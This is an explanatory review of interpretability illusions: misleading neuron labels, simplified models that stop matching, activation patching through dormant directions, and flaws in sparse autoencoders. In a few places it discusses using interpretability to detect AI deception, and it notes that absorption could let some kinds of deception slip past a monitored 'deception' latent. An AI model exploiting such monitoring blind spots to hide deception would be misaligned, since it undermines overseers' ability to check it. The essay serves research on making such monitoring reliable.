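# Can interpretability findings mislead? Interpretability illusions and the faithfulness of explanations

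## What does it mean for an interpretability finding to mislead?

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning research that tries to explain what a neural network does from its internal workings. People design the procedure that trains a network but do not specify what the network learns, as Barez, Wu and colleagues point out in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). Researchers have to work that out afterwards. Many hope this will reveal dangers that ordinary testing misses, such as deception, but that depends on the explanations being right. Some explanations look well supported but do not reflect the model's computation. Researchers call these interpretability illusions, though they do not always agree on which cases qualify.

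A network processes an input in layers, and each part of the network produces a list of numbers called its activation. BERT, a language model that Google researchers introduced in 2018, produces 768 numbers for each piece of text at each layer, so an activation can be pictured as a point in a space with 768 dimensions. A neuron is one coordinate of that space, or one of the 768 numbers. A direction is a line through the space, and it can mix all the coordinates. To measure how far an activation x lies along a direction v, researchers take the dot product x · v, which multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. A neuron is therefore also a direction, with a 1 in one slot and a 0 in all the others.

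A feature is a property of the input that researchers think the model represents internally, such as "this text is in French". Early work looked for features in single neurons, but many neurons turned out to be polysemantic, meaning that they respond strongly to several unrelated things. One proposed reason is superposition, which Shi, Li and colleagues survey in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026). A space can have only as many perpendicular directions as it has dimensions, so a network that represents more features than dimensions must let their directions overlap. Much recent work therefore studies directions rather than neurons, often with sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn a large dictionary of directions.

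### Faithful explanations and useful ones

An explanation is faithful if it describes the computation the model actually performs, and merely plausible if it just makes sense to a person and fits the output. Barez and colleagues complain that current practice rewards persuasive explanations over faithful ones, because researchers often demonstrate how readable their results are and give less attention to whether those results match the model's mechanism. Even careful work can mislead, since several explanations may fit the same evidence. Barez and colleagues give the example of research on networks that learn group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic. Chughtai and colleagues published an account of the learned algorithm in 2023. In 2024, Stander and colleagues argued that it was incomplete and proposed another. In 2025, Wu and colleagues showed that both were incomplete and offered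 a broader account that covers them.

Faithfulness is also different from usefulness. *Position*, a paper on causal reasoning in interpretability (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), illustrates the difference with a chatbot that refuses harmful requests. If the activations at some layer predict whether the model will refuse, a researcher can say that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the layer computes refusal, because an earlier layer might encode something else that affects both the activations and the refusal. If she overwrites the activations and the refusal rate changes, she knows that an edit at this point works under the conditions she tried. Other parts of the network might do the same job, though, and the edit might fail against a new kind of jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards). It is harder still to say which change would have made the model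 refuse a particular prompt that it wrongly complied with. Even a correct answer holds only for that run, unless she also has a model of the mechanism.

The same reasoning applies to steering, where researchers add a direction to a model's activations to change its behaviour, for example to make it more polite. If this works, they have found a way to control the behaviour, but the direction may still mix several concepts, and it may change the output by a route the model does not normally use. Papers often blur the difference between controlling a behaviour and explaining how the model normally produces it. Joshi and colleagues took 186 claims from 50 papers and compared each claim's wording with what the method could establish. Roughly half of the claims can be read as stronger than the evidence supports. They had to judge a claim's strength from verbs such as "encodes", which some authors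 use loosely, so the figure is better evidence about the field's wording than about how many findings are false.

Some researchers think a finding can be useful without a faithful explanation. Nanda and colleagues argued in 2025 that researchers should choose measurable tasks that stand in for their real goals, and judge methods by success on those tasks. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a stand-in task is informative only if it rules out internal explanations that would pass the task and fail the goal. The disagreement seems to be about how far from the tested conditions a finding has to hold. Someone who can keep checking that a way of controlling a model still works may not need to know why it works, but knowing why matters more for a safety claim about situations that nobody has tested.

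### Neuron 221

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) describe an early, often-cited case in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They used a standard method for interpreting a neuron, which is to run a large set of texts through the model, find the ones that activate the neuron most, and look for what they share. For neuron 221 in BERT's final layer, the top sentences from the question-and-answer site Quora asked about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. Someone who saw only these sentences might label the neuron "song titles". In text from Wikipedia, the top sentences reported dated events, such as a football club's talks about a stadium in June 2006 and an air battle in September 1940. In novels, characters took a document from a briefcase, a business card from a pocket and a walkie-talkie out of a coat. Each interpretation fits the sentences it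 came from, but it would be a mistake to treat any one of them as the meaning of the neuron.

To see how general this was, the team ran 624,712 sentences through an unmodified BERT. The sentences came from four corpora: Quora questions, a question-answering dataset drawn from Wikipedia, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. For each sentence, the team kept the final-layer activation at a special position that represents the whole sentence. They then collected the ten most activating sentences for each of a random selection of neurons and directions, along with sets of ten random sentences as a baseline. Two annotators looked at each set and recorded any pattern they found. They knew which corpus the sentences came from, but not whether the set was a top-ten list or a random draw.

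| Origin of the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Random directions | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

The annotators found about 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four corpora. The row for random directions is more damaging. Annotators found patterns along these directions as often as they did for neurons, although there is no reason to expect BERT to make special use of a direction picked at random. A clear pattern among the top ten sentences is therefore very weak evidence that a direction has a special role in the model. The samples are small, but the gap between 80% and 14% is too large for that to matter much.

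Bolukbasi and colleagues offer three causes, one of which is that text corpora are narrow. Each of the four corpora occupies its own region of BERT's activation space, and a simple linear classifier could tell them apart with high accuracy. The sentences furthest along a given direction therefore differ from corpus to corpus.

That does not explain why there are patterns at all, which the team attributes to local clusters. BERT places similar sentences near one another, so the sentences at the far edge of a corpus in any direction tend to be neighbours. To test this, the team compared the distances between the top sentences with the distances from each to its nearest neighbours in the full space. The overlap between the two distributions averaged 0.026 where annotators had found a pattern and 0.010 where they had not (p = 0.0004). Both overlaps are low, and the difference was not significant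 at the usual threshold within either Wikipedia corpus alone. Some outliers also recurred among the top sentences. The most outlying 1% of Quora questions accounted for 48% of all top activations in that corpus, but the illusion persisted when the team excluded these outliers.

The remaining cause is that the annotators see patterns too readily. They also differed widely, with one recording 0.56 patterns per direction and another 1.6.

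The paper uses these results to distinguish three ways in which a model might represent a concept. A global concept has a direction that leads to more and more sentences about, say, mathematics from any starting point in the space. A dataset-level concept has such a direction only within the region that one corpus occupies. With a local concept, sentences about mathematics form a cluster, but no direction leads steadily to more of them. Someone who reads only the top ten sentences can easily mistake a local or dataset-level concept for a global one.

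BERT does seem to have some global directions. The team took 915 tokens (words or pieces of words) that were common in all four corpora. For each neuron, they sorted the sentences of a corpus into five equal groups by activation and checked whether a token's frequency rose or fell steadily from group to group. In any single corpus, between 23% and 30% of neuron–token pairs showed a steady trend. Chance would give 1.7%, because only 2 of the 120 possible orderings of five groups are steady. In all four corpora at once, 1.9% of pairs showed a steady trend.

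The 1.7% chance rate is for a single corpus, so it is the wrong baseline for the 1.9% of pairs that passed in all four. If the corpora were independent and only chance were at work, a pair would pass in all four about once in 13 million tries. The 1.9% amounts to some 13,000 pairs, and in most of these the frequency moved the same way in every corpus. Many of the tokens are everyday words such as "can", "is" and "are". Top-ten lists would be a poor way to find these directions, because if a direction combines ten global concepts, its top ten sentences might show one example of each and no visible pattern.

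The study covers one model and mainly its last layer, with only an informal look at two earlier layers. No one changed neuron 221 to see how BERT uses it. "Song titles" is wrong as a general description of the neuron, but the right description is still unknown.

### Simplified models that stop matching

A short label for a neuron makes only vague predictions, so it is hard to show that the label is wrong. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2024) studied explanations that make exact predictions. Researchers often simplify activations before interpreting them, for instance by keeping only the few directions along which the activations vary most. This produces a simplified model that they can run, so they can compare its answers with the original model's.

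The team trained small transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, on strings of nested brackets with 20 bracket types and up to ten levels of nesting. To close a bracket correctly, the model has to find the most recent one still open. It uses an attention head, which compares a "query" vector at the current position with "key" vectors at earlier positions and draws information from the best matches. The team simplified the queries and keys either by projecting them onto a few main directions or by replacing each one with the centre of its nearest cluster.

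With only four dimensions left, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on bracket structures from training. On new structures, the original still scored almost perfectly, but the simplified model's predictions differed considerably. Anyone relying on the simplification would have predicted failures that did not happen. Another simplification, which forced the head to attend only to its single best match, erred in the opposite direction. It agreed closely with the original except on strings nested more deeply than those in training, where it did slightly better. Friedman and colleagues suggest that the main directions capture coarse facts, such as whether a bracket's depth is odd or even. These may be enough for familiar strings, but the model relies on finer detail to generalise.

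They found a similar gap in somewhat larger models that predict the next character of Java code. Agreement between the original and simplified models fell on JavaScript, PHP and Go, but not on more deeply nested Java. The gap was larger for predictions that depend on precise context, such as repeating a variable name from earlier in a function. In that task, simplifying a single attention head cut agreement to 75% on Java and to as little as 61% on the other languages. These are still small models, and the authors think fitting the simplification to more varied data might close part of the gap.

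### What top-activating examples leave out

Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing an interpretation on several datasets, and some later work does so. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) studies neurons that promote one specific next token, which may well behave more consistently than neurons in general. Its top-activating prompts for each case came from at least two parts of the Pile, a deliberately varied collection of text. The authors acknowledge that the illusion could still occur if a neuron's activation peaks in only one kind of text, and they did not study weaker activations.

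Top examples also omit inputs that fit a label but fail to activate the neuron, and more varied data does not solve this problem. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, give the example of a neuron that fires only on pets and is shown six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The pictures that activate it all show pets, but they also all show animals, so a judge who sees only those pictures gives "pet" and "animal" the same perfect score. The researchers then took correct labels for real neurons and added random false matches until each label covered twice as many inputs. A score based only on highly activating inputs never detected these errors. They also ran the reverse test, deleting half of the correct matches. Five of the 18 scoring methods they examined clearly passed both tests.

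Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 to write and score labels for some 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested 300 of these labels, sampled from the top 0.6% by score. On average, the neurons fired on only 64% of the test inputs that fitted their label, and the labels covered only half of the inputs on which the neurons fired. A neuron labelled "days of the week" fired in a sentence about Wednesday but not in one about Thursday. The original scoring used only ten text samples per neuron, five top-activating and five random, and such a small sample will rarely contain a counterexample like this.

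A label can also accurately describe the inputs that activate a neuron or direction but reveal little about its effect on the output. Shi and colleagues make this point in general terms, and two recent studies of automated feature labels support it. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) reports mismatches between features' labels and the effects of steering with those features. In *From Input to Output* (2026), labels for the earliest layer matched activations best but initially scored 0.23 for describing effects on the output, compared with 0.47 for a much later layer. Further refinement raised both scores to about 0.7, so at least part of the problem came from the labelling method.

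Huang and colleagues also tested the neurons' effects directly through activation patching, which replaces the activations of chosen neurons with those from another input. If a group of neurons represents the year, giving them their activations from a prompt about 2000 should make the model answer "2001" when the prompt asks for the year after 2023. On most tasks, neurons picked by GPT-4's labels did no better than neurons picked at random. Neurons whose activations closely tracked the relevant words did far better, so the labels had missed relevant neurons. However, the information was spread over hundreds of neurons, and the team found no task in which changing a single neuron had the predicted effect.

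## If changing an activation changes the answer, has the mechanism been found?

Activation patching, which Huang and colleagues used to check neuron labels, is better evidence than a label because it is an experiment on the model's own computation. However, a patch can produce the predicted answer by a route that the model does not normally use.

### Patching one direction

Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". To patch a component, such as a layer, a researcher runs the model on the Eiffel Tower prompt and stores that component's activation. She then runs the model on the Colosseum prompt, but swaps in the stored activation. If the model now answers "Paris", the component probably matters for recalling where landmarks are.

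A whole component usually carries many kinds of information, so researchers often patch a single direction inside it. Let v be a direction of length 1, A the prompt they copy from and B the prompt they copy into. The two activations lie at p_A = v · act_A and p_B = v · act_B along the direction. The patched activation is

act_B + (p_A − p_B)v

Along v, the activation now has its value from prompt A. In every perpendicular direction it keeps its value from prompt B.

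Choosing v is the hard part, and in 2023 Geiger and colleagues proposed a method for it called distributed alignment search (DAS). The researcher first writes down a simple algorithm that the model might be using, with a variable such as "which city the landmark is in". The algorithm predicts what the model should answer if that variable had its value from another prompt. DAS then keeps the model's weights fixed and uses gradient descent to find a direction, or a larger subspace, for which patching produces these answers. The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of patches after which the model gives the predicted answer. IIA comes from the theory of causal abstraction, which defines when a network implements a simpler algorithm.

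### How a patch can create what it seems to find

Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for any direction in activation space that changes the answer in the right way when patched. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argue in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that the model doesn't normally use some of these directions in its computation. Patching along a direction v works only if the two prompts differ along v and movement along v affects the output. A learned direction can meet both conditions by combining two unrelated parts, one that differs between the prompts and another that affects the output.

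Let d be a causally disconnected direction, along which the prompts differ but which has no effect later in the model. Let s be a dormant direction, which could change the output but has the same value for both prompts. If d and s are perpendicular and have length 1, DAS can combine them into v = (d + s)/√2. The prompts differ along v only because they differ along d. Patching along v moves the activation by half of that difference along both d and s. The movement along d has no effect, but the movement along s changes the output.

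The paper illustrates this with a small network that takes in a number x and returns it unchanged. The input weights (1, 0, 1) produce three hidden values, (x, 0, x). The output weights are (0, 2, 1), so the output is twice the second value plus the third. The third value carries x to the output. The first also equals x, but it has no effect on the output because its output weight is 0. The second is always 0, but changing it would change the output.

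When we patch from x′ = 5 into x = 1, the hidden values start at (1, 0, 1). Patching along the third value gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as expected. Patching along the sum of the first two, (1, 1, 0)/√2, adds (2, 2, 0), so the hidden values become (3, 2, 1) and the output is again 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, although the third value, which normally carries the signal, is still 1.

### The test in GPT-2 Small

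The team tested whether this happens in a real language model, GPT-2 Small, using a task known as indirect object identification. Each prompt opens with a clause that names two people, such as Mary and John going to a store. It then repeats one of the names, as in "John gave a bottle of milk to", and the model has to supply the other, "Mary". Wang and colleagues had already worked out much of the mechanism. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause. Heads in layers 9 to 11 use this signal to copy the other name.

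The signal travels through the residual stream, a running total to which each part of the model adds its output. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) of layer 8 lies between the two groups of heads. An MLP is the part of a layer that processes each position in the text separately. Wang and colleagues had found that this MLP contributes very little to the task, so it was a good place to look for a misleading direction.

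Makelov and colleagues used DAS to learn one direction in the MLP's hidden activation and another in the residual stream after layer 8. They tested both on sentences with new names, objects, places and wording. They patched each direction between two sentences that differed only in the order of the names in the opening clause. "Mary" is correct in both, but a patch that overwrites the position signal should direct the later heads to the wrong name.

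The main measure was the logit difference. A logit is the score a model gives to a possible next token, and the difference between the logits for "Mary" and "John" is the logarithm of the odds between them. This difference averages about 3.5 on this task, or odds of 33 to 1 for the right name. A patch that cuts the difference by 100% makes the two names equally likely on average, and a larger cut makes the wrong name more likely.

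The MLP's structure allows a further check. A matrix maps its 3,072-dimensional hidden activation to the 768-dimensional residual stream, so the matrix has a null space of at least 2,304 dimensions, where changes don't affect the layer's output. The team removed the null-space part of the learned direction and patched along only the remaining, causally connected part. If the model really uses the direction, this patch should still change the answer.

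| What the patch replaced | MLP of layer 8: cut in logit difference | MLP: answers flipped | Residual stream after layer 8: cut in logit difference | Residual stream: answers flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its connected part only | 13.5% | 0.2% | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 0.0% | 123.6% | 54.8% |

Removing the part of the MLP direction that cannot influence the output also removes most of the direction's effect. Patching the whole MLP layer makes the model slightly more confident in the right name. The residual-stream direction keeps most of its effect in both checks.

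The check on the residual stream is less exact, because every direction there affects something later in the model. The team therefore approximated the null space with the directions that have no effect on three important name-copying heads. But other evidence supports the residual-stream direction. It has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction that most strongly shifts those heads' attention between the names, compared with about 0.03 for two random directions. The heads in layers 7 and 8 that Wang and colleagues identified are also the ones that move activations along the residual-stream direction.

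The MLP results could also mean that the layer contains two directions that both carry the signal and normally cancel each other out, and that patching one of them disrupts the cancellation. Makelov and colleagues accept that this fits the results, and that they have no general definition of the true explanation. They think this reading is unlikely, partly because their argument implies that such a direction exists in every MLP between two components exchanging a signal.

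They also generated an MLP with random weights, learned a direction in it with DAS, and added the effect of the patch to the real layer's output. This reduced the logit difference more than the original patch did. A random MLP has learned nothing about names, so success with DAS can depend on a layer's position in the model rather than on what the layer does. I think this is the most persuasive experiment in the paper.

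### Facts and fact editing

The team ran a similar test on factual recall in the larger GPT-2 XL. For a pair of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, DAS could find an MLP direction along which patching made the model give the wrong city. The effect disappeared when they patched only the connected part of that direction, and patching the whole MLP activation had almost no effect.

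This may explain a puzzle about fact editing. In 2022, Meng and colleagues introduced ROME, a method that changes a fact by making a rank-1 update to one MLP's output matrix. Hase and colleagues later found that such edits succeed even in layers that do not seem to store the fact. Makelov and colleagues show that, in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, ROME's edits are nearly equivalent to an intervention on one direction. That intervention also depends on the null space, and without its null-space part it raised the probability of the new answer by less than a thousandth of the possible amount.

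Relying on a dormant route is not a flaw in an edit, because an edit is meant to change the model. But a successful edit doesn't show that the layer had stored the fact.

### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that different inputs make activations vary in many directions, and there is no reason for that variation to avoid the null space of the next matrix, so a direction that tracks a variable faithfully can lie partly in the null space. They agree that directions like the one in the MLP will be common, but regard them as facts about how networks represent information.

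This is correct, and it means that a null-space part is not suspicious in itself, but it does not make the MLP direction a good description of how GPT-2 normally does the task. Wu and colleagues seem to agree. When they repeated the experiment, they reached an IIA of 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP, and concluded that the MLP carries hardly any information about name position.

They also object on practical grounds that nobody should have taken the MLP result for a discovery. They argue that an IIA of 4.2% is a failure to find anything, since earlier work with DAS had reached around 85%. They also distrust the logit measure, because a patch that lowers a model's probability for the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 cuts the logit difference by about half, even though the change in probability is too small to matter.

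That example is far from the actual case, in which a 46.7% cut from the average of 3.5 takes the odds from 33 to 1 down to about 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues add that models spread a signal over several components, so a component can matter even if changing it alone doesn't flip the answer. In the reply's own results, no single attention head in layer 8 scored above 0% IIA, yet Wu and colleagues agree that two of those heads are especially important. So a low IIA for one component does not show that it is irrelevant. Still, a researcher who relied on IIA would not have been misled by this direction, and the experiment is better evidence that the mechanism exists than that it has misled anyone.

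The objection to the factual-recall experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. DAS could succeed by learning to return the one answer in its training data, which would be little evidence of how the model recalls facts in general. Wu and colleagues would require many training examples and a separate test set, as in the name experiment.

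### What the toy network can settle

The reply also uses the toy network to argue that the null-space check rejects good directions. The network's output depends only on how far the hidden values lie along (0, 2, 1), so the connected part of any direction points along that line. For the "good" direction (0, 0, 1), the connected part is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Wu and colleagues patch along this vector without rescaling it to unit length, with x = 1 and x′ = 5, and get 1.8 instead of 5, so the check seems to have rejected the direction that carries the signal.

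But the vector has a length of about 0.45, and the patching formula requires a length of 1. Scaling the vector to that length gives exactly 5. This removes the discrepancy, although Wu and colleagues write in a footnote that scaling would make it larger.

This does not fix the original argument, because the "illusory" direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 also gives 5 after scaling. The connected parts of the two directions lie on the same line, so scaling turns them into the same vector. Without scaling, the "illusory" direction gives 2.6 and does better than the "good" one. Neither version of the check separates the two directions as Makelov and colleagues' argument requires, so the toy example cannot settle the dispute.

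Makelov and colleagues had conceded something similar in a footnote, where they call the toy example's distinction between faithful, disconnected and dormant directions artificial because it depends on the choice of axes. With axes along (1, 1, 0), (−1, 1, −2) and (−1, 1, 1), the "illusory" direction carries the signal, and the old "good" direction becomes a mixture of a disconnected direction and a dormant one. In GPT-2, a comparable change of axes would have to mix the MLP's activations with the residual stream. They argue against such mixing on the grounds that different components have different functions, but admit that their case is much weaker if it is allowed.

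Atticus Geiger, the second author of the reply, also co-authored the version that Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) published at the ICLR conference. That version keeps the word "illusion" and the same GPT-2 Small figures, but its abstract now attributes the problem to "naïve approaches" to subspace interventions. A new sentence in the introduction suggests that the effect is strongest when DAS overfits to a small dataset, which fits the criticism of the factual-recall experiment. The toy network is now in an appendix, without the note about axes, and the paper does not cite the reply. The revision seems to narrow the claim rather than retract it. Both versions recommend applying DAS to the residual stream and validating a direction with more evidence than its effect on the output.

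### Activations that no input would produce

This is difficult to answer partly because patching often puts a model into a state that no input would produce. In the toy network, every input produces hidden values of the form (x, 0, x). Patching along the "illusory" direction gives (3, 2, 1) and patching along the "good" direction gives (1, 0, 5), so both patches break this pattern.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that interventions commonly make activations diverge from natural ones. They compared natural and altered activations for distributed alignment search (DAS), sparse autoencoders, and patches that add the average difference between two classes, and found this divergence with all three methods.

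The drift is harmless to many claims if it stays in directions that later computation ignores. They call it pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway. Their example is a small network with three hidden units, where any positive output means "class A". The third unit is inactive for every natural input. Adding the average difference between the classes makes the network label both class-B inputs as class A, as a researcher would hope. One label changes through a unit that natural class-A inputs also use, but the other changes only because the third unit becomes active. A patch can also look harmless in the contexts a researcher tests but change the answer in others.

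Whether the drift is harmful therefore depends on whether the claim is about control or about the normal mechanism. Grant and colleagues reduced the drift by adding a penalty to DAS that keeps patched activations close to natural ones. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty reduced the drift without lowering IIA. They acknowledge that a hidden pathway may still be active when there is less drift, and they have no general method for telling harmful from harmless drift.

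Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, studied that problem by planting hidden pathways in four language models, including GPT-2 Small and Qwen2.5-7B. The pathways were inactive on all the test prompts, so the models behaved normally. Switching them off showed which successful patches had depended on them. When the task was to choose "he" or "she", DAS relied mainly on the planted pathways in 81–100% of its successes, excluding a type of pathway designed to be hard to detect. On subject–verb agreement, the share was at most 7% in GPT-2 Small but 38–76% in Qwen.

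Distance from natural activations was a poor warning sign. In the pronoun task, patches that worked through a planted pathway tended to be closer to natural activations than those that worked properly, by two common measures.

Planted pathways show what DAS will do if a shortcut exists, but not how often models contain one. In unmodified models, Liu and Chen forced later MLP neurons back into the ranges they occupy when the model gives the same answer naturally, and measured how much of the decision disappeared. Standard patches and ordinary DAS relied on unusual activity in at most 0.8% of successes for any model and task. The possible exceptions came from Qwen when the researchers barred DAS from both the direction it would normally find and the main directions of natural variation. When they excluded one or four of those main directions, about 30% of its successes on subject–verb agreement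 looked suspicious.

The low rates are encouraging, but they don't directly address the concern raised by Makelov and colleagues, who already expected fewer problems in the residual stream. All these patches were made there, and none in the hidden activations of MLPs. The check also missed nearly all wrong-mechanism successes when each neuron stayed within its usual range and only the combination was unnatural. It detected at most 2.6% of these, compared with 80–94% when a planted pathway pushed individual neurons outside their usual ranges.

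## Do sparse autoencoders find the features a model uses?

Unlike distributed alignment search, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't require researchers to choose a variable in advance. It learns a large dictionary of directions from a model's activations, and researchers then inspect each direction to work out what it might represent. Many hoped that these directions were the features the model uses, and that a large enough dictionary would contain them all. Someone could then check a model for deception, for example, by going through the dictionary.

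### How an SAE works

An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns an activation x into a much longer list of numbers f, and the decoder turns f back into an approximation of x, written x̂:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Each entry of f is a latent. In the simplest design, σ sets negative values to zero, so a latent is either off or active with a positive strength. Each latent has its own direction in activation space, stored as a column of W_dec. The decoder multiplies each active latent's direction by its strength, then adds the results and a constant.

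Training adjusts both parts to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its approximation. The second is a sparsity penalty, a constant λ times the sum of the latents' strengths. Raising λ leaves fewer latents active but makes the reconstruction worse. Some newer designs, such as TopK, drop the penalty and keep only the k strongest latents for each input.

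Neither term of the loss measures what the model does with the activation afterwards. A low loss shows that the dictionary describes the activations compactly, but quite different dictionaries can do that. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this on artificial activations whose true features they knew. They drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions, added about 20 of them together to make each activation, and trained four types of SAE, each with exactly 3,200 latents.

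When every feature was equally common, three of the four types of autoencoder reproduced about 67% of the variance in the activations but found almost none of the features. One of them closely matched only 3 of the 3,200 features. TopK found 99.9%, so the task was possible. In a more realistic version, where some features were much rarer than others, all four types reproduced about 71% of the variance. TopK found 43% of the features and the others 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common. Real features are probably neither random nor independent, so these percentages may not carry over to language models, but they show that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that an autoencoder has found the features.

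### Splitting and absorption

What a latent represents also depends on the size of the dictionary. In feature splitting, one latent in a small dictionary becomes several in a larger one. For example, a "mathematics" latent might split into "algebra" and "geometry" latents. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found an SAE with one latent for tokens starting with an uppercase L and another for tokens starting with a lowercase l. This split does little harm, since anyone looking for words that start with L can find both latents.

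Feature absorption is more misleading. A general latent stops firing on some of the inputs it should cover, because a more specific latent has taken over there. Suppose a model represents "starts with S" as a direction a, and the word "short" as a perpendicular direction b, both of length 1. "Short" always starts with S, so its activation is a + b. An SAE can reconstruct this in two ways:

| Latents active on "short" | Strengths | Sparsity penalty (before multiplying by λ) | Reconstruction |
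|---|---|---|---|
| Two, with directions a and b | 1 and 1 | 2 | a + b |
| One, with direction (a + b)/√2 | √2 | about 1.41 | a + b |

The reconstruction is perfect either way, so training favors the merged latent because its penalty is lower. To get that lower penalty, the "starts with S" latent has to stay off for "short", or the reconstruction would contain the direction a twice. The merged direction has a factor of 1/√2 because SAE training normally holds each direction to length 1. Otherwise, the SAE could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction by lengthening its directions and shrinking the strengths. TopK has no such penalty, but a merged latent still frees one of the k places for active latents.

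Chanin and colleagues produced the effect in a toy experiment with four perpendicular features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently. When the second feature occurred only alongside the first, the first latent stopped firing whenever the second feature was present, and the second latent's direction became a mixture of the two features.

They also found absorption in a real model, Google's Gemma 2 2B. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that learn one direction from labelled examples, to recognise a token's first letter. In one SAE, latent 6510 lined up well with the probe for S and fired on most tokens starting with S, but not on "short". Latent 1085, which responds to forms of the word "short", fired instead. Its direction was about a fifth as similar to the probe's as latent 6510's was, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar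 amount along the probe's "starts with S" direction. Setting latent 1085 to zero affected the model's answer about the first letter far more than setting any other latent to zero. The effect disappeared when they first removed the probe's direction from latent 1085.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones, and found more of it in wider and sparser dictionaries. Their measure probably undercounts absorption, because it ignores cases where the general latent still fires weakly. *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of standard tests for SAEs, reports that this partial absorption is common. As with neurons, a list of top-activating examples will not reveal the problem. Someone monitoring a "deception" latent could therefore miss any kind of deception that has its own latent.

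The same arithmetic can favour a single latent for "blue square" over separate ones for "blue" and "square", if the dictionary has room for all the combinations. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) found such compounds in large SAEs, including an "Einstein" latent that broke down into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They also found that small SAEs missed some information altogether, so they doubt that any dictionary size gives a complete set of indivisible units.

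### What the reconstruction leaves out

An SAE never rebuilds activations perfectly, and the missing part may affect the model's output. In 2024, Gurnee replaced activations in GPT-2 Small with their SAE reconstructions and, for comparison, with random points at the same distance from the original activations. In the residual stream, the reconstructions changed the model's next-token probabilities 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did, as measured by KL divergence, a standard way to quantify how far one probability distribution is from another. The SAE's errors seemed to fall on information that the model used.

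Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, confirmed the result but questioned the comparison with random directions. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and GPT-2 is less sensitive to a purely random direction than to one that reflects this variation. Lee and Heimersheim therefore moved activations along the difference between two other real activations, or between two artificial ones with matching statistics. These changes generally had about as much effect as the SAE errors, although this varied by layer.

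The SAE's reconstruction errors no longer look unusually harmful for their size. Still, the reconstruction often disturbed the model at least as much as an arbitrary realistic change of the same size, and a good reconstruction should disturb it less. The errors are also far from random. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* reports that a linear function of the original activation predicts about half of the error vector and over 90% of its length. Larger and smaller SAEs mostly reconstruct the same contexts poorly, so a bigger dictionary may not eliminate the errors.

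### Same data, different latents

If SAEs uncovered a model's own features, training one twice should give roughly the same dictionary. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same data in the same order and changed only the random seed, which determines the starting weights. They paired the latents of two SAEs one to one to maximize overall similarity, once using encoder weights and once using decoder weights. A latent counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

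Two SAEs trained on Pythia 160M, a small open model, had 32,768 latents each and shared only 42% of them. On the larger Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with 131,000 latents each shared 30%. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in any one had no match in the other eight.

Many of the unmatched latents were hard to interpret, but some had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted where it fired with a score of 0.865 out of 1. The other SAE had no similar latent. Any single training run therefore misses features that another run would find. The overlap between SAEs grew with longer training and shrank with larger dictionaries, and it was greater for SAEs trained with the older L1 penalty than for TopK SAEs. TopK did best on artificial data, so the ranking of designs depends a good deal on the test.

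Later work suggests that the disagreement is less serious than it appears from these percentages. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the latents that reappear across seeds carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The unstable latents have little effect individually and mostly respond to rare surface patterns in the text. In a synthetic model, different SAEs found the same low-dimensional subspace but divided it along different axes.

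Researchers may also have stopped training some SAEs too early, because the reconstruction loss can level off long before the dictionary settles. *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* describes SAEs trained on a small transformer that does modular arithmetic. The loss levelled off by the 20th pass through the data, but agreement between dictionaries trained from different seeds kept rising for more than 1,000 passes.

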